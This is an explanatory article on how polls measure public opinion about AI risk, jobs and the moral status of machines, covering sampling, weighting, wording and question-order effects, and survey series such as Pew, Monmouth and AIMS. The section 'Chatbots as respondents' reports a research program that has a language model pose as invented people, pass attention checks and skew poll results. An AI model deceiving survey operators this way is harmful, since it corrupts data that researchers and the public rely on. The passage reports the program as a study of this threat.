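# Public opinion on AI risk and the moral status of machines, and how far it predicts action

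## What does a poll about AI measure?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field think of the technology, from its effect on their jobs to the chance that it ends human life. It includes views on whether a machine could ever matter morally for its own sake. Nearly all the evidence comes from opinion polls, most of them American. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited than concerned. In September, 64% thought the technology was developing too quickly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). How well such figures predict votes, laws and changed habits depends partly on what the pollsters measured.

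### Drawing the sample

A US pollster questions a thousand or so people to describe more than 260 million adults, and the soundest way to choose those people is at random. Pew draws household addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small advance reward, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Those who join form a probability panel, a pool of respondents recruited by random selection from the whole population, which lets statisticians calculate the sampling error. Pew surveys panel members repeatedly and pays them $5 to $20 each time.

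Most people asked to take part in a poll don't. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the June survey lists 3,488 completed interviews out of 4,069 panel members invited, a response rate of 86%. But only 12% of the people Pew approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited to the panel joined, and 40% of those who joined were still active in June. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

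An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of gift cards. The pollster then adjusts their answers to resemble the population. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), this method is far cheaper and accounts for much of the growth in polling since 2000, but its errors may be twice as large on average.

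Both kinds of poll need weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Suppose half the people in a sample have a degree, but only 35% of the population does. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. If 40% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates worry about AI, the raw figure is 50% and the weighted figure is 53%. Pew weights on about a dozen characteristics at once, including age, education, race, religion, party, internet use and vote in 2024.

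### The margin of error

Two random samples from the same population will differ a little by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the figure that interviewing everybody would produce. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, where the margin is widest.

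Monmouth University, in New Jersey, telephoned 1,005 American adults in the spring of 2015 to ask about AI. The margin of error for a sample of that size is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,005), or about 0.031, which matches the plus or minus 3.1 percentage points that Monmouth published. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a pollster needs four times as many interviews to halve it. The margin for a subgroup depends on the number of people in that subgroup. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, gives a margin of 6.9 points for a group of 200.

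Weighting widens the margin of error because a few heavily weighted people can shift the total. Statisticians call this the design effect. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated its AI questions with 805 adults, it reported a margin of 5.7 points after allowing for the design effect, compared with the 3.5 points the simple formula would have given. That makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people.

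This arithmetic doesn't work for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows each person's chance of being included. Since 2015, AAPOR's code has let pollsters publish a measure of precision for such samples if they describe the model behind it, under terms set out in AAPOR (2016). This measure, usually called a credibility interval, has the same plus-or-minus form as a margin of error, but it rests on assumptions about volunteers that are hard to check.

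### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. It doesn't cover the error that arises because some people had no chance of being selected, some refused, and some misunderstood the question or shaded their answer. Election polls give a rough idea of how much error these problems add, because they can be checked against the vote. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. There is no official count of how many Americans were actually worried about AI in June 2026, so the equivalent error for these polls is unknown.

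Refusals bother statisticians most. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a presidential poll for which callers had tried more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. If an analyst assumes nothing about the people who did not answer, the true level of support for a candidate could lie anywhere in a band as wide as the share of non-respondents. By their formula, the total margin of error is about 49 points either way, and a bigger sample would barely narrow it.

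That is a deliberate worst case. Nobody believes the refusers are unanimous, and Dominitz and Manski go on to show how partial knowledge of them shrinks the band. Still, it makes plain how much every poll depends on an assumption: that within each weighting group, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. For AI one can imagine the assumption failing. If older people without degrees who join online panels are more at ease with technology than those who stay away, weighting by age and education will not repair the difference. (Pew's weighting by internet use, and its telephone interviews for people who prefer them, should help somewhat.)

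Keeter argues in *Polling course overview*, a teaching text from Pew, that polls on issues hold up well once properly weighted, and that small errors matter less in them than in polls of a close election. This seems right for a result like 52% against 9%, but small errors matter more when the figure is near 50% and a few points decide whether a newspaper can report a majority.

### Four things a question can measure

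Even with a perfect sample, a pollster could be measuring any of several things: which side a person takes (direction), how strongly they take it (intensity), how much the issue weighs with them compared with other issues (salience), or what they say they will do about it (expected behaviour).

Ruth is an invented poll respondent who works as a bookkeeper. When a pollster asks whether the government should slow AI down, she says yes, and that she feels somewhat strongly about it. Her answer counts in full towards the majority for slowing AI. When the pollster asks what will decide her vote, she names rent, her mother's care and the local hospital. She drafts her letters at work with a chatbot, and she has never contacted a politician about AI and has no plans to.

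Her neighbour Tom, an illustrator, gives the same first answer. But he has lost commissions to image generators, would change parties over the issue, and is going to a meeting on Thursday. A question about the direction of opinion cannot distinguish him from her. Intensity is also not quite the same as salience. A retired teacher down the road might say "very worried" and mean it, but think about AI only twice a year.

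Pew's question about concern and excitement mainly measures the direction of opinion. Monmouth's scale, which runs from "very" to "not at all" worried, also measures intensity, so the reported figure depends on the cut-off. The same 2015 answers can be reported as 44% worried or 16% very worried. Salience, or how important people consider an issue, needs a separate question, and it can change while direction does not. Keeter uses abortion as an example. After the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, Pew found no dramatic change in how many Americans wanted it legal, but the share of registered voters calling it very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August.

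These distinctions matter for prediction because strongly held attitudes tend to guide behaviour better than weak ones. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) cites an analysis of four studies in which people who were more certain of an attitude acted on it more consistently, though the effect was small to medium. Asking people directly what they will do does not solve the problem. Roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections, and many of them feel some pressure to tell a pollster that they will.

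In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 public opinion survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions concerned what people know or believe about AI, and far fewer concerned what they feel or do. They warn that the database barely represents the poorer countries of the Global South.

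### Answers without opinions

Some people who answer a poll question had no view on it beforehand and make up an answer on the spot, which political scientists call a non-attitude. In a classic demonstration around 1980, George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. A third took a firm position, according to the university's notice *Vanity Fair* (University of Cincinnati, 2019). YouGov later tried the question in Britain, where 9% supported repeal and 9% opposed it (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*).

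When Monmouth polled people about AI by phone in 2015, 30% had never heard the term and 35% had read or heard nothing about recent developments. Yet only 1% answered "don't know" when asked whether intelligent machines might threaten the human race. Worry was about as common among people who had heard nothing (47%) as among those who had heard a lot (44%). The interviewers had already defined AI by then and did not offer "don't know" as a choice, which gave people some information and mildly encouraged them to answer. Some people probably formed their opinions during the call.

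A related problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) describes it as a prominent concern in survey design. It arises when questions ask people to agree or disagree, as much of the polling on the moral standing of machines does.

### Three questions about machine minds

A being has moral status if others ought to take its interests into account for its own sake. If kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, the dog has moral status, while a car has none if kicking it is wrong only because it belongs to somebody. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and many people think it is what gives the dog moral status.

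The moral status of machines involves three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether a machine could ever feel anything, whether any of today's machines do, and what people would owe one that did. A person can believe that no computer will ever feel pain and still think it would be wrong to torture one that did, while someone else can suspect that a chatbot already has feelings and not care.

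The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021, has separate questions on whether and when AI might become sentient, the minds of existing systems, and how people should treat sentient AIs. In the first wave, reported by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, about 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and about 48% agreed that they belong in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. Both statements assume the AIs are sentient, so neither figure measures how many Americans believe machines can feel. "No opinion" is a reasonable answer on this subject, but the percentages exclude everyone who chose it.

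### Who asks, and since when

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit, is the main funder of Pew Research Center's surveys, according to the center's *Methods 101* (2018). AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses NORC's probability panel. Gallup, a private company, also has a probability panel and often shares the cost of its AI surveys with a partner. Quinnipiac University pays for its own polls, and its interviewers call random telephone numbers. YouGov surveys its opt-in panel for media and commercial clients. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit, hires the polling firm Ipsos to recruit AIMS respondents in line with the census. Outside the United States, the European Commission pays for the Eurobarometer, whose interviewers mostly visit randomly chosen homes, and the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes have surveyed British adults through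 probability panels.

Pollsters were asking about AI before most of these series began. In 1987 Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 39% expected more harm. Monmouth reused the question and got 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, which is little change in 36 years. In 2015 Monmouth also added a question about how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of those asked, 16% were very worried, 28% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 27% not at all worried.

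Over the next few years American pollsters asked about AI only occasionally, mostly in connection with regulation, privacy and jobs. Pew began asking about concern and excitement in 2021, the year AIMS started. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. When Monmouth asked the existential question again two months later, 55% of all adults (the same base as before) were worried, including 25% who were very worried.

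Sampling error is a poor explanation for the 11-point rise. Combining the two published margins gives a margin of about 6.5 points for the change, or a little under 8 if the 2015 poll had the same design effect as the later one. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, suggested that Monmouth's definition of AI, which mentions computers "being able to think for themselves", might have frightened people. But Monmouth used that definition in both years, so it could have raised both figures without causing the increase. The order of the questions is more likely to have distorted the result. In 2023 the question on human existence followed new ones about ChatGPT, students cheating and a federal agency to regulate AI, which may have made some respondents anxious.

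Soon afterwards, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and the research group Rethink Priorities followed on 14 April 2023 with a poll of 2,444 that extended YouGov's work. The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) show a single jump in the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and almost no change since. Monmouth University (2025) closed its polling institute that July, so another pollster will have to ask the 2015 question if it is to be asked a third time.

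## How far do sampling and wording move the results?

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute gave the AIMS questionnaire to two groups of American adults. Ipsos and its partner panels supplied 1,099 respondents. Another 1,510 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in academic studies and supplies participants for much of the research on how people see machine minds. The researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

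Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the Prolific and Ipsos groups showed statistically significant differences on 82% of the items, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among respondents with an opinion, 66% of the Ipsos group and 57% of the Prolific group supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI and felt less moral concern for it.

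Most of the gaps measurable on a scale were modest. On a seven-point measure of how threatening AI seems, the Ipsos group averaged 4.72 and the Prolific group 4.47. In samples this large, even small differences are statistically significant, so the 82% is better evidence of consistent differences between the panels than of large ones.

Changing the panel altered more answers than a year and a half of AI news did. AIMS used the same recruitment and almost identical questions in late 2021 and spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch, and Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. That count is a little conservative because they corrected for the number of comparisons.

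### Why adjustment did not close the gap

Fewer than 1% of the Prolific group had left school without a diploma, compared with 10% of the Ipsos group. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos group. The Prolific group was also more liberal and less religious. If these differences explained the groups' answers, a researcher could correct for them by weighting the responses.

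Pauketat and colleagues tested this with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed for studying pay gaps. It splits the difference between two group averages into two parts:

gap = (difference in the groups' make-up × effect of make-up on answers) + remainder

The remainder is the part of the gap that arises because similar people in the two groups answer differently. On the AIMS scale for how much mind people see in existing AIs, which runs from 0 to 100, the Ipsos group averaged 45.6 and the Prolific group 40.6, a gap of 5 points. Make-up accounted for minus 44% of that, or about −2.2 points, which leaves a remainder of 7.2, so adjusting for make-up would widen the gap. The minus sign means that Prolific should have scored higher, given who was in each group. People who read and watch more about AI tend to see more mind in it, and Prolific has more of those people.

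Differences in the samples' make-up, such as age, schooling and politics, explained at most 8% of the gap between Prolific and Ipsos volunteers on any of the six scales. Most of the gap comes from something the researchers did not measure, which might be practice at taking surveys or care in reading them.

The Ipsos group may have been more inclined to agree, or to pick higher numbers, whatever the question. Prolific's averages were lower on all six scales, including both perceived threat and moral concern. That is odd, because *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found that people who felt more threatened by AI tended to care less about how it was treated. A general tendency to agree would raise both scores. The 2024 comparison didn't test this explanation, and one result fits it badly, since more people on Prolific (41%) than in the Ipsos group (35%) said yes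 when asked whether AI could ever be sentient.

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos figures as the standard because the Ipsos sample matched the census more closely on education and income than the Prolific sample did. But both samples were opt-in. Ipsos filled its quotas with volunteers from its own iSay panel and from firms such as Dynata and Disqo, so the comparison shows that at least one sample is off, but not which. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the study, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, one of the researchers acknowledged that online samples may have other biases nobody has identified. The researcher added that using Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than using Prolific and takes perhaps twice as long.

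Few researchers have paid for high-quality samples. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, only 18% of 112 AI studies used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustment.

### What happens to people with no opinion

Pollsters also have to decide what to do with people who don't take a side. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 17% said that sentient AIs already exist, 45% said that they don't, and 38% were not sure. If a researcher drops the unsure, the share of believers becomes

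17 ÷ (17 + 45) = 27%

Nobody has changed their mind, but roughly one person in six has become more than one in four.

For this question, Pauketat and colleagues publish the 17% figure, which is a share of all respondents. For agree-disagree statements, they leave out anyone who chose "no opinion". They do this for the 66% who would ban sentient AI, and for the 2021 figures on respect (75%) and the moral circle (48%). They also do it for the agree-disagree statements in the 2023 supplement on AI safety, such as those on banning AI smarter than humans. For the supplement's other questions, they count everyone. These are the yes-or-no questions, a question on the pace of AI development, and the questions on extinction and a pause borrowed from YouGov. When they average several statements into a scale, they score "no opinion" as the midpoint, 4 out of 7.

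Excluding people with no opinion changes the results more when there are more of them. In 2021, according to Pauketat and colleagues, an average of 17% chose "no opinion" on the statements about treating sentient AIs well. If the statements about respect and the moral circle each drew that average, the 75% for respect would become 62% of all respondents, and the 48% for the moral circle would become 40%. The average for the statements on bans was 15%, which would reduce support for a ban that year from 58% to about 49%. Only about 4% had no opinion on the matching statements about animals. Leaving these people out therefore hides how much less settled opinion is on AI than on animals.

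Leaving out people with no opinion is defensible, since a person with no view on machine sentience is not an opponent of protecting it. But the result is misleading if a headline presents a share "of those with an opinion" as a share "of Americans". Reports can also leave out people with views in the middle. In a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. Reporting only the first two figures would suggest a public with two pessimists for every optimist and omit the largest group.

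### Rewording the pause

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest AI systems. YouGov (2023) asked about it on 3 April, in the same large survey as its question on extinction. It mentioned "more than 1,000 technology leaders" and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that the wording was one-sided, so a few days later YouGov randomly split a new sample of 1,000 between three versions: one with no arguments, the original, and the original with the critics' case added. Rethink Priorities then wrote its own version, stating only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed.

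| Poll, April 2023 | Wording | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Letter quoted | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Letter quoted | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Letter and critics quoted | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | Both sides, milder terms | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

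YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 5 points. With about 333 people per version, two versions would have to differ by some 7 or 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. (YouGov's 57% appears as 58% in Rethink Priorities' account and elsewhere.)

The larger drop, from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, occurred with the same wording. By then, news of the letter had faded a little, YouGov had restricted the sample to citizens, and the question about the pause came after a series of questions on human extinction instead of before them. Any of these changes could have contributed.

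Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain its lower figure. But its poll also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and recruited respondents through Prolific. Judging by the AIMS comparison, using Prolific could by itself shift the result on a question like this by several points. Because the wording and the sample changed together, this poll can't separate their effects.

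In all five versions, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Pauketat and colleagues repeated YouGov's original question between May and July and found slightly more support than YouGov had. It is clear that more Americans liked the idea of a pause than disliked it in the spring of 2023, but less certain that most liked it, because 51% is too close to half.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

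The pause questions all concerned the same proposal, but in many polls people give their opinion of "AI" without being told what the term covers. They might have in mind a chatbot, a fitness tracker or a robot in a film.

Two well-known polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said the opposite. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. To find out why the results differed, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults matched to the census on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had in mind when they answered. It reported the results in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*

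Most respondents had pictured tools like ChatGPT and judged them by their own experience, such as whether the tool saved time or found information. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had considered effects on society, including lost jobs, surveillance and the concentration of profits in a few companies. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

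Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind determined their answers entirely. The interview came after the answer, and a person who has just said that AI does more harm than good will naturally cite unemployment when asked to explain. In the replication, also, only 20% disagreed overall, about half the Ipsos figure. But a gap of 31 points between the two groups is hard to dismiss, and it fits the way the two polling firms word their questions. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which invites people to think of things they use, while Pew asks about the growing use of AI in daily life, which is a question about where society is heading.

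The question format also shifts the results in the same direction. Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with a favourable statement, while Pew names both concern and excitement and lets people say they feel both equally. According to AI Impacts, 45% chose that middle answer when Pew first asked in 2021. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper who drafts her letters with a chatbot, could sincerely tell Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited.

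Changing the term for AI may matter less than changing its definition. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Zhang and Dafoe asked people which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, and got much the same answers whichever term they used. Monmouth's 2023 poll, which described AI as computers that can think for themselves, found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a few months later, the direction of opinion was reversed, with 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Rethink Priorities suspects that the definition explains the difference, but its answer scale also had more steps, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to choose the middle.

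### Agreeing, and what came before

Acquiescence makes people more likely to agree with statements in agree-disagree questions. Researchers can measure this effect by asking people whether they agree with a statement and also whether they agree with its opposite. The 2023 AIMS supplement did this by including statements for and against regulation that slows down AI. In an invented example, if 70% of people agreed with the supporting statement and 45% with the opposing one, at least 15% must have agreed with both. True support would probably be nearer 62.5%, halfway between the 70% who agreed with the supporting statement and the 55% who did not agree with the opposing one.

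Most AIMS statements about sentient machines have no such partner. Pauketat and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and add that people may give the respectable answer when a question is plainly about morality. They take some reassurance from respondents also calling AI threatening and saying that it should be subservient to humans. But respondents expressed those views by agreeing with statements too, so this is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who agrees that AIs deserve respect, that they are dangerous, and that they should serve us may hold a complicated position or may just tend to agree with statements.

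There is another warning sign in the 2023 supplement, which removed the word "sentient" from several statements. A majority still agreed that AIs deserve respect and that torturing them is wrong. Some people may want courtesy towards any machine, but others had perhaps never paid much attention to the word. (Researchers who reworded a similar agree-disagree question about banning slaughterhouses saw support fall steeply.)

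Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones, as may have happened in Monmouth's 2023 poll. YouGov's April polls give the best test of this for AI, and question order appears to have made little difference there. The original survey asked about extinction straight after the pause question, which quoted "profound risks", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The follow-up moved the pause question later, first asked about human extinction in general, and let people say that AI could not possibly cause it. The result was again 46%. In November, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) recorded 43% among 1,989 adults.

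Naming a specific danger raised concern. When YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without giving a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named nuclear weapons as the cause, 66% were. Taken literally, the two results are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than the general event that includes it. A poll that names AI as a cause of extinction will also raise reported concern somewhat for this reason.

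Answers about sentience shift even more easily. In the 2021 AIMS survey, Americans divided between yes, no and not sure on whether AI could ever be sentient, yet most of the same people thought it likely when asked how likely it was within 100 years. These two questions came in a fixed order after a long series about how to treat sentient AIs, although AIMS shuffles many of its other questions. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that a long questionnaire about sentient AIs probably implied that such AIs were possible.

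### Polls with a cause

Advocacy groups commission many of the polls that reach the news. In the summer of 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that argues for restraining AI, released a poll in which 76% of voters, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, saw AI as a potential threat to human existence (DailyAI, *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals*). The Miami radio station WIOD reported the same party figures in *Poll* (2023) but attributed them to "a new poll from YouGov", which had supplied the respondents. It did not mention the institute, so listeners could not tell that a group with a position on AI had commissioned the questions.

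The sponsor influences the poll by choosing what to ask and which answers to publicise, and there is no need to suspect anyone of faking data. This question asked whether AI "could" someday threaten humanity's existence, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. Four months earlier, YouGov asked in its own question whether people were concerned, and 46% said they were. When Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was within 50 years, 22% said at least moderately likely. The near-identical figures for the two parties are more informative than the 76%, because a leading question would probably sway both parties.

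The Sentience Institute also has a stake in its subject, since it studies how people come to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings. But it publishes its questions and data and registers its predictions before each survey wave, so outsiders can check the results.

### Chatbots as respondents

Everything so far assumes that a person filled in the questionnaire. Online surveys try to catch careless people and crude bots with attention checks. The 2023 AIMS supplement had one that began like an ordinary statement about the history of robots and ended with "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." Any current language model would pass this check, as would a person who agrees with every item without reading it.

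Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that uses a language model to answer online surveys. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The program answered as an invented person, kept track of its earlier answers, and wrote in a style suited to that person's education. It could also be instructed to push a poll in one direction. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

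The experiment measured what a program can do, not how many answers in existing polls came from programs. Opt-in panels are the most exposed to such programs, because anybody can sign up and each completed survey earns money. A panel that recruits by letter to randomly chosen addresses is much harder to fill with invented people, though a real member could still give the questionnaire to a chatbot. The AIMS waves of 2021 and early 2023 came before such programs were cheap and capable. Later opt-in polls are more exposed, so a change between an old wave and a new one may partly reflect programs answering in place of people.

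### Which results are sturdy and which are fragile

Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the 2024 Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. If about 15% of people had no opinion, as in 2021, including them would lower the Prolific figure to 48%, with 37% opposed. Using Prolific and counting people with no opinion are both reasonable decisions, and together they would reduce a two-thirds majority to less than half, though supporters would still outnumber opponents.

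The robust results in these polls are those where one side leads by a wide margin across different firms, samples and wordings. Support for a pause exceeds opposition in this way, as does support for regulation, though the margin for regulation varies a lot. Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency for AI and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities found 70% and 21% with a very similar question. The level of concern about extinction also held steady through 2023 when pollsters kept the same question.

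Exact percentages are unreliable, and so is any claim that a majority holds a view when the figure is within about 10 points of 50%. Overall judgments of whether AI is good or bad are less reliable still, because they can reverse with the definition or answer scale used. Findings on opinions about what people owe sentient machines are the least reliable, because they come mainly from asking volunteers whether they agree with statements about beings that many of them are not sure could exist.

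## What do people expect AI to do to jobs and daily life?

Pew asks the same question of the same kind of sample every year, so differences in wording or recruitment explain little of the change in its results. The share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, jumped to about 52% in 2023, and has stayed close to that since. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that younger and older people have moved in opposite directions.

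| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among under-30s is less likely to be chance than a single year's change would be, because they moved 8 points in the same direction two years running. Excitement in that group fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. The drop in concern among those aged 50 to 64 is harder to explain.

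Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October. Park (2026) reports in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that the shares of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and school education both rose sharply, driven by young adults.

### Fewer jobs

In the June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs again rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64.

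Gallup gets a higher figure for a shorter period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University in Massachusetts, reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. It would be odd if more people expected losses over 10 years than over 20, and they probably don't. Pew counts the "not sure" group in its total. Without that group, Pew's figure becomes

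71 ÷ (71 + 10 + 5) = 83%

which is close to Gallup's.

The Bentley-Gallup series also shows that opinion on AI can improve, though most of the improvement was lost within a year. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

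On balance, most of the past year's growth in the share of people who think AI does more harm than good came from those who had thought it did equal amounts of each. The share who think it does more good fell only slightly, to 9%, and 52% now think it does equal amounts. Among adults under 30, the "more harm" share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so it was already rising when the country as a whole was least worried.

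Answers to Pew's question showed little of the improvement, perhaps because a person can decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited about it. The swing in Gallup's series is a reason not to assume that any one trend will continue, but it comes from a single question.

Americans soured on AI even as their ratings of its abilities improved on some tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, Gallup found that the share who say AI is worse than people fell 7 points for driving a car and 5 points for giving medical advice. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, however, more people still rated AI worse than humans than rated it better.

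### The country's jobs and one's own

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In August 2026, 27% of US workers were worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier and 13% in 2017, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Marketplace (2023) reports that the figure was fairly flat until 2021, then rose 7 points to 22% in 2023.

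Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults for the latest poll. If about 700 of them had jobs, the margin of error for a change between two such polls would be around 5 points before weighting. The rise since 2025 is therefore only a little larger than chance might produce, but the doubling since 2017 is much larger.

Most people expect fewer jobs while only a minority fear for their own, and these views are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the forecast of fewer jobs would be correct, and nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. The surveys also differ in what they ask. Pew and Bentley-Gallup ask all adults what they expect over the next one or two decades, while Gallup's workplace survey asks workers whether they worry that technology in general, not just AI, will soon take their jobs. A 60-year-old welder might expect machines to take over her trade in 15 years but not worry about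 it, because she will have retired.

Workers' answers about their own jobs also depend on how pollsters word the question. When Gallup asked workers in February how likely it was that technology would eliminate their job within five years, 18% thought it likely, up from 15% in 2025, according to the news site LatestLY. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll, publicised by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, that asked whether workers expected AI to replace their job. Only 4% of white workers and 12% of Black workers did.

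Some of the gap might also come from people assuming that bad things happen to others. Pew tested something close to this in February 2026, when it asked 5,119 adults how AI would affect society and "them, personally" over 20 years, with the same answer options for both. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves. A positive effect on society was expected by 16%, and 23% expected one on themselves.

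With matched questions, the gap in negative answers is 9 points, compared with 44 points between Pew's 71% and Gallup's 27%. This suggests that differences between the questions account for much of the larger gap, though the February questions asked about life in general, so the result may not hold for jobs. People also have evidence about themselves that they lack about the country. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while most of the rest didn't use them.

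Worry about one's own job seems more likely to change what a person does day to day, because it concerns a specific loss and the person can respond by retraining, joining a union or looking for other work. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, may tell Pew that AI will mean fewer jobs and still assume that her firm will need somebody to chase invoices. Tom, the illustrator, has already lost commissions and can't assume that his own work is safe. With roughly 160 million Americans in work, 27% is more than 40 million people, enough for a political movement if even a few of them act.

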